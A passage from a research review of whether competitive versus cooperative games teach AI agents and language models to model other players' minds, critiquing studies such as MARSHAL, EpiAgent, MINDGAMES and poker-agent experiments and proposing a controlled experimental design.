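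MARSHAL also allows a rough comparison of competition with cooperation. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on each of the three games and one on all three. They then tested each model in two systems in which several copies solve a problem together. In the first, the copies argue opposite sides before a judge, and in the second they cooperate. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

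| Training | Alone | Debating copies | Cooperating copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three games | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for collaboration. The claim about debate has some support, but in the cooperative system the poker model did exactly as well as the Hanabi model. The differences are also small, since the largest gain on any one benchmark in the two group systems was 10 points on the mathematics competition AIME, or three more correct answers out of 30. The games differ in length, rules and reward as well as in whether the players compete, so even a clear difference would not show that competition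 was the cause.

The argument that the model learned theory of mind is based on the model's written reasoning. After a hint in Hanabi, the model writes, "Maybe they want me to play this card?" In the cooperative system, it writes that its partner gave an answer without the closing word that ends the conversation, and that the partner may be unsure. These are only examples, and there is no count of how often the original model wrote such things.

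Yuan and colleagues also sorted the errors that debating copies of the model made on one science benchmark. After training, errors such as ignoring another copy's message or drifting off the task fell by 11.5%, compared with about 7% for errors such as bad formatting. The trained model therefore seems to pay more attention to what its partners write, which is a weaker ability than representing what they believe.

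*GameSmith* (2026) extends the training to synthesised zero-sum games, and *One Model, All Roles* (2026) applies self-play to social conversation.

### A separate reward for beliefs

*EpiAgent* (2026) measures whether a language model's beliefs about its opponent improve during self-play. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on a bargaining game and a five-round version of Kuhn poker. Before each game, the program secretly gives each player a persona that encourages a certain style of bargaining or betting. The opponent is still a copy of the model, but its style changes from game to game, so inferring that style can help the model play better.

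At each turn, the model first writes a guess about the opponent's persona, then chooses a move based on the guess. Training alternates between the two steps. The moves earn the game's reward, plus a bonus for variety. The guess earns a prediction reward:

$$r = \log p(\text{what the player observes next} \mid \text{history, own move, guessed persona})$$

The model itself supplies the probability, which is reasonable because a copy of it plays the opponent. In the earlier poker example, one type of player bluffs 60% of the time and another 10%. If the opponent bluffed, guessing the first type earns log 0.6, or −0.51, and guessing the second earns log 0.1, or −2.30. The model can learn to make better guesses without anyone telling it the true persona.

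The guesses became more accurate over training in both games. The researchers did not report accuracy for a model trained only to win, so the experiment can't show whether competition alone would have improved the guesses. They also trained a version that writes guesses but gets no prediction reward. As second player, it averaged 0.204 in bargaining and 0.031 in poker, while the full version averaged 0.321 and 0.091.

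The researchers then replaced the model's guess with either a random persona or the true one. This causal intervention on a written belief is easier to interpret than a change to a hidden state. The table shows average rewards against one fixed type of opponent.

| Belief given to the model | Bargaining, first player | Bargaining, second player | Poker, first player | Poker, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
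| Random persona | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True persona | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The model's own guesses recovered between 70% and 80% of the difference between a random and a true belief in three of the four columns, but only 23% for the second player in bargaining. A random persona is usually wrong and can mislead the model, so these differences overstate the benefit of having a belief over having none. The result still shows that the model's choices depend on what it believes about its opponent, at least when the designers make it write the belief down first.

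### Training directly on questions about minds

A model that scored higher on a theory-of-mind benchmark after playing games might only have become better at answering test questions. Researchers can estimate this effect by training models on such questions directly. In a typical benchmark, the model reads a story in which people move objects while others are out of the room, then answers where somebody believes an object is. Harder questions are about one person's belief about another's belief, as in "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks the beans are?"

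Two studies gave reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning reliably teaches language models theory of mind. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that small models trained this way did not gain an ability that generalized. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that models with 7 billion parameters learned to track beliefs in readable reasoning that carried over to new tests, while in models with 3 billion or fewer, accuracy rose but the reasoning shrank to short, nearly meaningless text. Supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct answers, often worked as well as reinforcement learning.

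Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, traced much of the problem to the benchmarks. They asked a strong language model to look for simple rules that might answer the questions without reasoning about minds, then tested each rule on other questions. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, revealed the answer. They found serious shortcuts in four of eight popular benchmarks.

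In Hi-ToM, the correct answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. Following this rule requires no reasoning about what others think, and it gives the correct answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of those at recursion depths 3 and 4.

Training on a flawed benchmark lowered accuracy on a different one. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, another of the four benchmarks. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62% to about 95%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning produced this result, so the fault lay in the questions rather than the training method.

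They then trained models on the four benchmarks that passed the check. The table shows accuracy on one of them, OpenToM, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | OpenToM | OpenToM after small changes that reverse the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| Supervised | 83% | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89% | 81% |

The changes were minimal, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", so a model that relied on surface patterns should fail on the new version. Models trained with reinforcement learning lost about half as much accuracy as models trained with supervision. They had no advantage on questions at recursion depth 1, but were about 10 points more accurate at depth 2 and 11 points more accurate on questions about a character's attitude. A model trained only on depth-1 questions answered 74% of depth-2 questions correctly after reinforcement learning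 and 65% after supervised training, compared with 46% for the untrained model. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without written reasoning scored 79% on OpenToM, below supervised training.

The evidence for transfer between benchmarks is weaker. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, the model's accuracy rose by 9 points on ExploreToM, which Zhong and colleagues had flagged for shortcuts, but by only 3 points (from 67.5% to 70.4%) on ToMATO, which passed their check.

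Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, address a model's failure to predict what a character will do even when it correctly infers what the character believes. In the story of the barista Noor, a coworker secretly swaps her milk. A model might infer that Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk and still predict that she will replace it. Oh and colleagues therefore rewarded models for writing one if-then rule before the answer. For example, the rule might be that if Noor thinks she has oat milk, she will make the latte with it.

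This method averaged 74.2% accuracy across five model sizes and four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free reasoning. For the two largest models, the gain was 10 to 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, both of which have shortcuts according to Zhong and colleagues. The gain was under 5 points on the other two benchmarks, where the models had less room to improve. The best model scored 68% on Hi-ToM, so it had not discovered the rule that gives 95%.

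The reward depends on the form of the rule and the correctness of the answer, but not on whether the rule is true or whether the model uses it. Oh and colleagues tested the rules by giving them to another model, GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly raised its accuracy. Rules from smaller models lowered it, even though those models had learned to answer more questions correctly themselves.

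### Answering questions and adapting to a player

In their position paper on broken benchmarks, Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another player will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to that player. Even a sound benchmark tests only the literal kind. Suppose a player wins at matching pennies by matching the opponent's coin, and the opponent plays heads 70% of the time. A model that forecasts this correctly but plays heads in half the rounds has only the literal kind, and wins 50% of rounds. A player that always copies the opponent's last move wins 58% without forecasting anything, so some adaptation needs no model of the opponent.

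In two-choice games, a player's winnings can rise while its beliefs stay inaccurate. Xie and colleagues point out that every forecast above one half leads to the same best move. If the true probability is 55%, a forecast of 99% is badly wrong but still leads to the right choice.

In one of their reinforcement learning runs, the model learned to beat a simple habit in hide-and-seek, but this did not help it against stronger players. As seeker, the trained model won about 88% of rounds against a script that repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. It won about half against an opponent that reasons at recursion depth 2, and about 41% against GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues have no matching results from before the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

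In another run, the model was rewarded for accurate forecasts. Its stated forecast, recommended move and final move agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of one half. The model had learned to give consistent answers in the right format without learning to predict its opponent.

### The MINDGAMES competition

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a larger test of play against unfamiliar opponents, a competition held for the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players repeatedly divide troops among three battlefields in secret. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players talk before each decision. In Codenames, one teammate gives one-word clues to help the other find secret words. Secret Mafia is a social deduction game with six players.

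The most successful entry in the first three games was a version of Qwen3-8B that the team In2AI had trained with reinforcement learning. It ranked first both among small models and in the division without a size limit, ahead of an entry that only prompted OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Training on games can therefore produce strong play against unfamiliar opponents. The ranking doesn't show whether the model adapted to each opponent, because a good fixed strategy would also win.

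Several teams reported that their agents did not adapt to their opponents. RLGaming, which placed third among small models in those three games, found that its trained agents had overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. The organizers conclude that many trained agents had learned to exploit the opponents they met in training. Winning may not require a language model, since a network with 6.8 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than Qwen3-8B, won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games.

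The reliability of the rankings depends on the game, largely because agents often made invalid moves. The table covers the final stage.

| Game | Games played | Games with an invalid move | Consequence of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ends |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | None recorded | The program enters "cooperate" instead |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | The game ends at once |
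| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Often corrected, but a second error in a row is fatal |

In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked small agent made an invalid move in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player did so in 129. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12, so many wins went to agents that outlasted the others. The organizers trust the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma most. In Codenames, the rankings mix strategic skill with the ability to follow the rules. The organizers suggest treating any ranking as a measure of reliability rather than strategy if more than about 30% of games contain errors and those errors typically end games before half their expected length.

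The choice of score also affects how well agents appear to perform. The competition used TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill from match results and changes the estimate more after a surprising result. In Secret Mafia, the small agents had positive TrueSkill ratings although their total rewards were close to zero, while agents in the unlimited division showed the reverse pattern.

The organizers have published a frozen set of strong, reliable agents so that researchers can test new agents under identical conditions. This solves the problem of opponents who break the rules, but a team could now train against these agents and learn their habits.

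### Poker agents that keep notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) studied whether language models form opinions of their opponents without any training on the game. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, played Texas hold'em against one another for 100 hands, each starting with 10,000 chips. Some groups could keep a file of notes between hands, and others were forbidden to create files. Some groups got advice on poker strategy, and others were told only to play and to track their opponents. Lin and Hou ran each of the four combinations five times, for a total of 20 runs.

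They used a language model to grade the notes from level 0 to level 5:

- At level 0, the notes contain nothing about particular opponents.
- At level 1, they record frequencies, such as how often a player folds.
- At level 2, they describe character traits, such as "aggressive player".
- At level 3, they make conditional predictions, for example that a player who checks after betting is probably weak.
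- At level 4, they justify a plan by such a prediction.
- At level 5, they describe what the opponent thinks of the agent.

GPT-4o graded a sample of the notes again and gave the same level 79.5% of the time. Lin and Hou also distinguished simple bluffs from targeted ones, in which an agent bluffs because it expects a particular opponent to fold. One agent noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", then raised three times with a weak hand until Doyle folded.

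| Notes | Poker advice | Highest level in the notes (average over runs) | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a targeted bluff | Opening moves that match a cautious strategy chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 67% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% | 68% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 14.0% | 0% | 79% |
| No | No | 0 | 19.8% | 0% | 78% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behavior that resembles theory of mind. Their comparison can't support this because they graded only the notes, so agents that were forbidden to write notes had to score zero whatever they inferred during play. The same problem affects targeted bluffs, because an agent without notes leaves no record of why it bluffed. The p-value of 0.008 for the difference in levels is the smallest that five runs against five can give.

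Lin and Hou also describe the behavior as emerging without prompting. But they told the agents that received no poker advice to track their opponents, and keeping a notes file encourages an agent to write about its opponents.

The accuracy of the notes is a better test of opponent modeling. Lin and Hou compared 56 labels with the opponents' actual play, for example checking whether a player labeled aggressive raised more than the others at the table. The labels pointed in the right direction in 31 of 56 cases (55.4%). Random guessing would land at least this far from 50% about half the time (p = 0.50), so there is no evidence that the labels beat chance. Stronger labels did tend to go to players who differed more from the rest (a correlation of 0.36, p = 0.005), so the agents may have noticed that somebody played unusually but been wrong about how.

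This is less surprising because all three players were copies of one model, so the differences between them came mainly from chance and from their own notes. The agents had little to detect, but they still wrote confident descriptions of their opponents.

The evidence that the notes changed the agents' play is mixed. For 43 pairs of players, Lin and Hou compared an agent's play before and after it first labeled an opponent. The change was about twice as large as the change around an arbitrary point in the game for agents without notes, but the effect was not significant in one of their statistical tests (p = 0.26). Agents with notes also departed more often from the strategy chart, which Lin and Hou interpret as exploiting opponents. But the chart recommends cautious play for a full table, and good players enter far more hands when only three people are playing. Departing from it may therefore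 be an improvement unrelated to the opponent.

The study can't show that the notes helped anyone win either, because all the players at a table had the same setup and one player's gain was another's loss. Lin and Hou report that the average gap between the richest and poorest player was 45,246 chips in the group with notes and advice. That is impossible with only 30,000 chips at the table unless players could buy more, which Lin and Hou don't mention.

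The experiment shows that language models with a memory file, without training on poker, write elaborate descriptions of their opponents and give them as reasons for bluffing. Further experiments could test whether the agents predict their opponents' moves and rely on their notes when choosing their own. Researchers could ask every agent, with or without notes, what it expects each opponent to do before each hand, then compare the answers with the actual moves. They could seat different models at one table so that the opponents differ more. They could also swap an agent's notes on two opponents halfway through a game. If the agent relies on its notes, it should then start bluffing the player whom the notes now describe as timid.

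## Experiments that vary competition and hold the rest fixed

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers have to change the players' incentives and nothing else. Yuan and colleagues compared models trained on poker with models trained on Hanabi, but those games differ in more than incentives. The most thorough experiments that change only incentives use simulated populations, where the same reasoners can play a competitive game and a cooperative one.

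### Simulated players with a built-in recursion depth

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, wrote programs that reason at recursion depths 0 to 4. A depth-0 player estimates how often its opponent makes each choice. A depth-1 player predicts a depth-0 opponent's next move by working out how that opponent would update its estimate. A depth-2 player assumes that its opponent is at depth 0 or depth 1 and has to infer which. In hide-and-seek, a depth-0 seeker that has often found the hider on the left looks left again, and a depth-1 hider expects this and goes right.

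Each pairing of depths played 512 rounds of two games:

- *Hide-and-seek* is zero-sum. The seeker gains 1 and the hider loses 1 if they choose the same place, and the reverse happens if they don't.
- *Battle of the sexes* is mostly cooperative. Both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. The average payoff and the equilibrium that Devaine and colleagues report imply that a player gets 2 for meeting at her own favorite, 0.5 for meeting at the other's, and −1 for a mismatch.

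In hide-and-seek, players that reasoned about their opponents at greater depth beat shallower ones. The depth-0 player almost always mispredicted a depth-1 opponent's next move. But the deeper player's advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew, because a very deep player considers many possible kinds of opponent and so predicts a simple one less accurately.

In battle of the sexes, two depth-0 players or two depth-1 players failed to coordinate, while players of different depths did well together. Two depth-2 players also coordinated, because one usually came to believe its partner was at depth 0 and the other came to believe its partner was at depth 1. Both beliefs were wrong, but they led the two to behave like players of different depths. Depth beyond 2 brought no advantage.

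Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution with replicator dynamics, in which a type spreads if it earns more than the population average. If $x_k$ is the share of players at depth $k$ and $A_{kj}$ is what depth $k$ earns on average against depth $j$, the share changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\,(f_k - \bar f), \qquad f_k = \sum_j x_j A_{kj}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f_k$ over the whole population. In hide-and-seek, depth 0 died out first, then depth 1, and so on until only depth 4 remained. In battle of the sexes, depth 0 died out quickly and the population settled at one third depth 1 and two thirds depth 2.

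A stable mixture arises because each type earns more than the other when it is rare. In an invented example, depth 1 earns 0 against its own kind and 0.8 against depth 2, while depth 2 earns 0.6 against depth 1 and 0.5 against its own kind. If a third of the population is at depth 1, both types earn 0.53 on average. If depth 1 becomes more common, its members meet one another more often, earn less than depth 2 and decline again.

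When the simulated players played both games, the mixture of depths 1 and 2 replaced depth 4 if a large enough share of the games were cooperative. In longer series, a smaller share of cooperative games was enough.

Devaine and colleagues also added players that always follow the Nash equilibrium, but these did not persist under any combination of cooperation and game length. An equilibrium player can't lose on average in hide-and-seek, but it can't exploit shallower players either. Simple reinforcement learners, which repeat whatever has worked before, survived only when games lasted eight rounds or fewer.

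In 2013, de Weerd and colleagues found that competition favors less depth than this. Their players played four zero-sum games. Rock-paper-scissors and two variants of it were played in series of 20 games, and a bidding game in series of 50. Each player has a learning speed, the weight it gives to the latest observation. At a speed of 0.6, seeing paper once raises a player's estimate of the chance of paper from 30% to 72%. Players at depths 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents one level below them, and won almost every round of rock-paper-scissors if both sides learned quickly. Players at depth 3 beat those at depth 2 only narrowly, and lost to some slow learners. In rock-paper-scissors, players at depth 4 beat those at depth 3 only if they also learned faster.

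They suspected that three options leave too little room for deep reasoning, so they tried five, but depth 3 still had only a small advantage. The pattern also held in series of 100 games. The disagreement with Devaine and colleagues about depth 4 therefore probably comes from how the players learn. For example, the players in the 2013 simulations assume that every opponent learns as fast as they do.

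### Simulated negotiations

Both sets of simulations test how much rivalry favors deeper modeling of other agents. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) kept the rivalry the same and changed how predictable the game was. Three players stand on a board of colored tiles and need chips of matching colors to reach their goals. Two of them, the allocator and the competitor, each offer the third a trade, and she accepts the better offer or neither. A depth-0 allocator learns only from which offers the third player accepted before.

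On a board that never changed, reasoning at depth 1 instead of depth 0 raised an allocator's score by at most 2 points. When every game had a new board, chips and goals, a depth-1 allocator gained 22 points from negotiating, while a depth-0 competitor gained none. The depth-0 player never saw the same situation twice, so it kept demanding all the chips. If a study finds more modeling in a competitive game than in a cooperative one, the reason may therefore be only that the competitive game was less predictable.

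The extra depth often benefited the other side. On the unchanging board, two depth-0 players gained 15.0 points each, and the player who chose between their offers gained 21.4. When both were at depth 2, they gained 14.4 each and the chooser gained 28.1, because each offering player expected the other to make a generous offer. Depth 4 added nothing in any version.

Modeling other agents more deeply can also be a disadvantage. In *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population* (Berends, 2024), 60 simulated agents with theory-of-mind depths of 0 to 2 traded resources. When an agent failed to collect enough in time, it died and a copy of another agent replaced it, occasionally with a different depth. Depth-1 agents made the best deals, but negotiations without a depth-0 agent took up to eight rounds longer. In most runs, only the depth-0 agents survived. They also did best when agents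 remembered their trading partners, although deeper agents then survived somewhat longer than they did without memory.

The design partly explains this result. The deeper agents often repeated offers that the other side had already refused, and many pairs had no trade that would help both. Berends expects fixing the repeated offers to shorten the negotiations and improve the deeper agents' chances.

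### What selection favors and what learning produces

In all these simulations, the researchers supply the reasoning. Each player's maximum depth is fixed, and evolution can only multiply the types that the researchers included. Depth 4 won hide-and-seek partly because it was the deepest type available. The results show how much a given depth would earn in a given game, much as the value of knowing the other agent shows how much a perfect model would earn.

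A neural network starts with no ability to reason about other agents, and training strengthens whatever raises its reward given its current behavior. Training may produce a simpler strategy instead. The teammates in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* came to favor particular landmarks, and agents in self-play can store the right response to copies of themselves in their weights. Training may also fail to produce the reasoning, as with the plain agents in Raileanu and colleagues' coin game. The simulations therefore can't replace an experiment with trained networks.

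### Why competition makes no difference against fixed co-players

The most obvious experiment would train a network against a pool of scripted players, calling them rivals in one condition and partners in the other. It would find no difference, for a reason that follows from the definition of the learning problem. Let $\sigma_z$ be the rule by which a co-player of type $z$ chooses its actions from the history of play, and let $r$ be the learner's reward. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

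$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\sigma_z}\left[\sum_t r(a_t, b_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions in round $t$. To make the co-player a rival, researchers credit it with $-r$. To make it a partner, they credit it with $r$. But a script ignores its reward, and the co-player's reward appears nowhere in $J$. The best policy and the value of knowing the other agent are therefore the same in both conditions. If the two training runs also use the same random numbers, they produce the same network, weight for weight.

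In the earlier matching pennies example, knowing whether a script favors heads or tails raises the learner's win rate by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. The gain is the same whether the script is counted as losing or winning when the learner wins. Researchers could also reverse the learner's reward, so that it wins when the coins differ instead of when they match. Against scripts that ignore the learner's choices, this only swaps the names of the learner's two actions, so the gain is still 20 points.

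Ostrow and colleagues' network learned to identify its opponents in this kind of setting. They describe the game as competitive, but the network would have learned the same thing if they had called its scripted opponents partners. The only rivalry came from certain scripts, the bias detectors, which were designed to exploit the network's habits. The same is true of the first stage in which Weis and colleagues trained agents against scripted players in the prisoner's dilemma.

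Devaine and colleagues argue that if one player's actions can't influence the other, the other doesn't need to consider what she believes and can just track her behavior. Beliefs about beliefs become useful only when each player can influence the other.

People behave differently toward rivals and partners even when the task is the same. In *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) tested 120 four-year-olds with a hiding game. Each child hid stickers under one of two cups and then told an experimenter where to look. The experimenter always believed the child. In the competitive version, the child hid one sticker and kept it if the experimenter guessed wrong. In the cooperative version, the child hid two stickers, and the child and experimenter got one each after a wrong guess. In both versions, the child earned one sticker by pointing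 to the empty cup.

The younger four-year-olds planted the false belief more often in the cooperative version, and the older ones did equally well in both. The two groups improved at the same rate over the four rounds, and neither a memory question nor a test of self-control showed the same pattern. Adults playing online with a script also did better when cooperating, winning 71% of the stickers compared with 51% when competing in one study, and 81% compared with 66% in another.

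A learner that starts from nothing could not show this difference, so it must come from what people bring to the game. They may dislike tricking somebody for their own gain, though the adults' ratings of how they felt about it did not explain the effect. They may also expect a rival to stop believing them. Tsoi and colleagues found that adults, but not four-year-olds, changed their answers between rounds more often when competing, as they might if they were trying to stay unpredictable.

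A language model could bring similar expectations from its training text. The words "opponent" and "partner" in the prompt might therefore change how it plays even when the rewards stay the same, so experiments have to use the same prompt in every condition.

### How competition can still matter

Competition can affect a learner by changing how its co-players respond to it. Suppose a learner in matching pennies wins when the coins match, and its co-player notices that it plays heads 60% of the time. A rival will switch to tails, so the learner wins only 40% of rounds, while a partner will switch to heads, so the learner wins 60%. The learner therefore has a reason to track what the other player has noticed, since it does better by hiding its habit from a rival and showing it to a partner.

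In both cases the agent can get around the problem without modeling anyone. It can choose at random against a rival and stick to one side with a partner. Only an experiment can show which of these shortcuts training finds first, and how much modeling the agent learns before then.

Competition also affects which co-players an agent meets. Imagine that researchers save copies of the co-players during training and use them as the pool for a new learner:

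| Where the pool comes from | Co-players in the pool | Wins without knowing the type | Wins knowing the type | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run with rivals whose habits keep shifting | Half play heads 70% of the time, half 30% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| One run with partners | All play heads | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Many separate runs with partners | Half always play heads, half always tails | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

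These pools are invented, but the third row follows the pattern of the Hanabi agents, whose separate training runs developed different conventions. Researchers would conclude that competition makes modeling worthwhile and cooperation doesn't if they drew partners from one run, and the opposite if they drew them from many, so they would learn little about competition itself from either result.

### Experiments that changed the rewards of learned agents

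In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two neural networks together on the video game Pong, one for each paddle. When a player misses the ball, that player loses 1 point and the other gets $\rho$ points. The researchers varied $\rho$ between −1 and 1. At $\rho = 1$ the game is zero-sum. At $\rho = -1$ both players lose a point whenever either misses, so they share the goal of keeping the ball in play.

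Competing agents learned to serve quickly, because a new rally was a chance to score. Cooperating agents delayed the serve, because they could only lose points by playing. They also hit the ball straight across instead of bouncing it off the walls. In some rallies, both moved their paddles to the top edge and passed the ball back and forth along it for a long time.

The question needs an adjustable setting like this one, but Pong is a poor place to look for models of other minds. Both players see the whole screen, so the only thing hidden from each is what the other will do next. Two paddles that stay at the top edge don't need to predict each other either. Tampuu and colleagues measured play, such as hits per rally and the time before each serve. These measures can't show whether a network represents the other player's plans.

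Changing $\rho$ also changes the learner's own reward. An agent is rewarded for scoring at $\rho = 1$ but not at $\rho = -1$, so the two agents would face different problems even if a script controlled the other paddle. A difference between them could therefore come from the reward alone, regardless of how the other player responds.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varies the degree of competition in a game where one agent sends a message and the other acts on it. The agents learned to communicate even in partly competitive games, in proportion to how much their interests agreed. The paper distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which the sender exploits the receiver. Agents can learn to do either without representing each other's beliefs, because a sender only has to learn which messages lead to good outcomes. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023),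 a review of research on agents that develop their own languages, found little work on the effects of competition or how to balance it with cooperation.

Changing incentives can also change what agents see. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents gather resources and learn skills in a shared world. They could attack each other in one condition and shared a reward in another. The threat of attack drove the agents apart, and they achieved less. Agents that rarely see one another have little evidence about what the others want, so a comparison like this could find less modeling under competition just because the agents stayed apart.

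### What differs between the existing studies

The best evidence from a competitive game comes from Ostrow and colleagues, and the best from a cooperative game comes from Mon-Williams and colleagues. The two studies differ in nearly every condition that could affect modeling. The last column of the table lists experiments that changed one of these conditions while keeping the same basic game.

| Condition | Ostrow and colleagues | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Experiments that varied it |
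|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Zero-sum | Shared | Tampuu and colleagues; *Emergent Communication under Competition* |
| Training pool | 310 scripts in three classes | Partners with different speeds | Both studies; Weis and colleagues |
| Memory | Recurrent network | Recurrent network | Mon-Williams and colleagues; Tessera and colleagues |
| Hidden information | The opponent's strategy | The partner's speed at two jobs | Weis and colleagues, who revealed the strategy; Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, who widened the agent's view |
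| Influence over the other agent | Some scripts react to the agent's choices | The agent can assign jobs | Mon-Williams and colleagues |
| Difficulty of the task | Two options per round | Moving, cooking and serving in a kitchen | Petran and Edelkamp, who varied the food supply; de Weerd and colleagues, with built-in reasoners |
| Fact the probe predicts | Class of strategy | Working speed | Jaderberg and colleagues, for facts about the game world |

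Most of the experiments that varied the training pool, hidden information or influence over the other agent found large effects. Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when a label identified the agent they faced, and Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents represented their partners' speeds less accurately when they couldn't assign the jobs. A difference in any of these conditions could therefore be mistaken for an effect of competition.

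A network that has to find out how fast a cook works will hold information about speed, and one that has to find out which side of the coin an opponent favors will hold information about habits. Comparing the accuracy of probes for these two facts mostly shows which fact is easier to read from a network. Probes can be compared only if they predict the same fact about the same kind of co-player.

### A design that could separate the explanations

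A full experiment would keep the game, network design and amount of training the same, and vary only the co-player's interests and whether it learns.

The dial should act on the co-player's reward and leave the learner's alone. The learner then pursues the same goal in every condition, so researchers can compare scores directly and test all the agents with the same unfamiliar co-players. Multiplying the learner's reward by a number is not enough to set the dial, however. A co-player that receives 0.1 times the learner's reward wants exactly the same outcomes as one that receives all of it. To have partly conflicting interests, the co-player needs a stake of its own:

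$$r_{\text{other}} = \alpha\, r + (1 - |\alpha|)\, w$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from −1 for a pure rival to 1 for a pure partner, and $w$ is the co-player's private interest.

Suppose the learner in matching pennies wins 1 for a match and loses 1 for a mismatch, and $w$ is 1 when the co-player plays its favorite side and 0 otherwise. The favorite is the hidden trait, and it varies between co-players. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the co-player plays its favorite unless it thinks the learner is at least 75% likely to choose the other side. At $\alpha = -0.5$, it plays its favorite unless it thinks the learner is at least 75% likely to choose that same side. In both conditions, the learner can gain by working out the co-player's favorite and what the co-player expects. At $\alpha = -1$ or $1$ the favorite no longer matters, so the researchers would have to measure the value of knowing it at every setting.

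Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, offer software that already separates the payoffs of a game from the rewards that agents learn from. It contains twenty games for two to six players who decide how much to cooperate, and each game has three reward settings. An agent can learn from its own payoff, from the average payoff of all players, or from

$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\, \pi_j$$

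where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to agent $j$'s payoff. For a game based on a joint venture between Sony and Samsung, the weights are 0.86 for Sony, which depended heavily on its partner, and 0.64 for Samsung.

Because the weights are never negative, the software has no purely competitive setting. Researchers could add one by allowing weights down to −1. In a two-player game, the rewards would then be $\pi_1 - \pi_2$ and $\pi_2 - \pi_1$, which sum to zero. They would also have to change only the co-player's weight, since changing the learner's weight would alter the learner's own problem, as in Pong. Pant and Yu report that some learning algorithms broke down numerically under some reward settings but not others. A comparison of probes is meaningful only if the agents have learned equally well in all conditions.

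The experiment would cross the dial with three kinds of co-player:

- *Fixed* co-players are scripts that ignore their reward.
- *Learning* co-players train alongside the learner and pursue the reward that the dial gives them.
- *Replayed* co-players are frozen copies saved during the training of the learning co-players. A new learner meets them in random order.

The replayed co-players are as varied as live rivals or partners, but they no longer adapt their weights to the learner. If a learner models them as well as it models live ones, competition worked by supplying varied opponents. If it models them less well, the co-players' adaptation to the learner mattered.

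The researchers would then examine each learner in several steps:

1. They tell a copy of the trained agent the co-player's hidden trait and train it further, to find out how much it would gain from knowing.
2. They train probes for the same three facts in every condition: the co-player's favorite side, its next move, and its estimate of what the learner will do. They compare each probe with the same probe on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels, and with a network trained only to predict the recorded games.
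3. They shift the hidden state toward "the co-player will play heads". The learner wins by matching in every condition, so it should play heads more often, and a random shift of the same size should have no such effect.
4. They repeat the probes and shifts with co-players from other training runs, including learners trained at a different setting of the dial.

To measure the co-player's estimate of the learner, researchers need a co-player whose beliefs they can look up. The programs by Devaine and colleagues would work because they compute their beliefs explicitly. Although nobody trains these programs, they are not fixed co-players in the sense used here, because their choices depend on their payoffs. The same program hides from the learner when their payoffs conflict and coordinates with it when their payoffs match.

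Ten runs of Hidden Agenda with the same settings ended in three different patterns of play, so researchers would have to compare many runs in each condition.

The hypotheses make different predictions about how strongly the learner represents and uses facts about its co-player:

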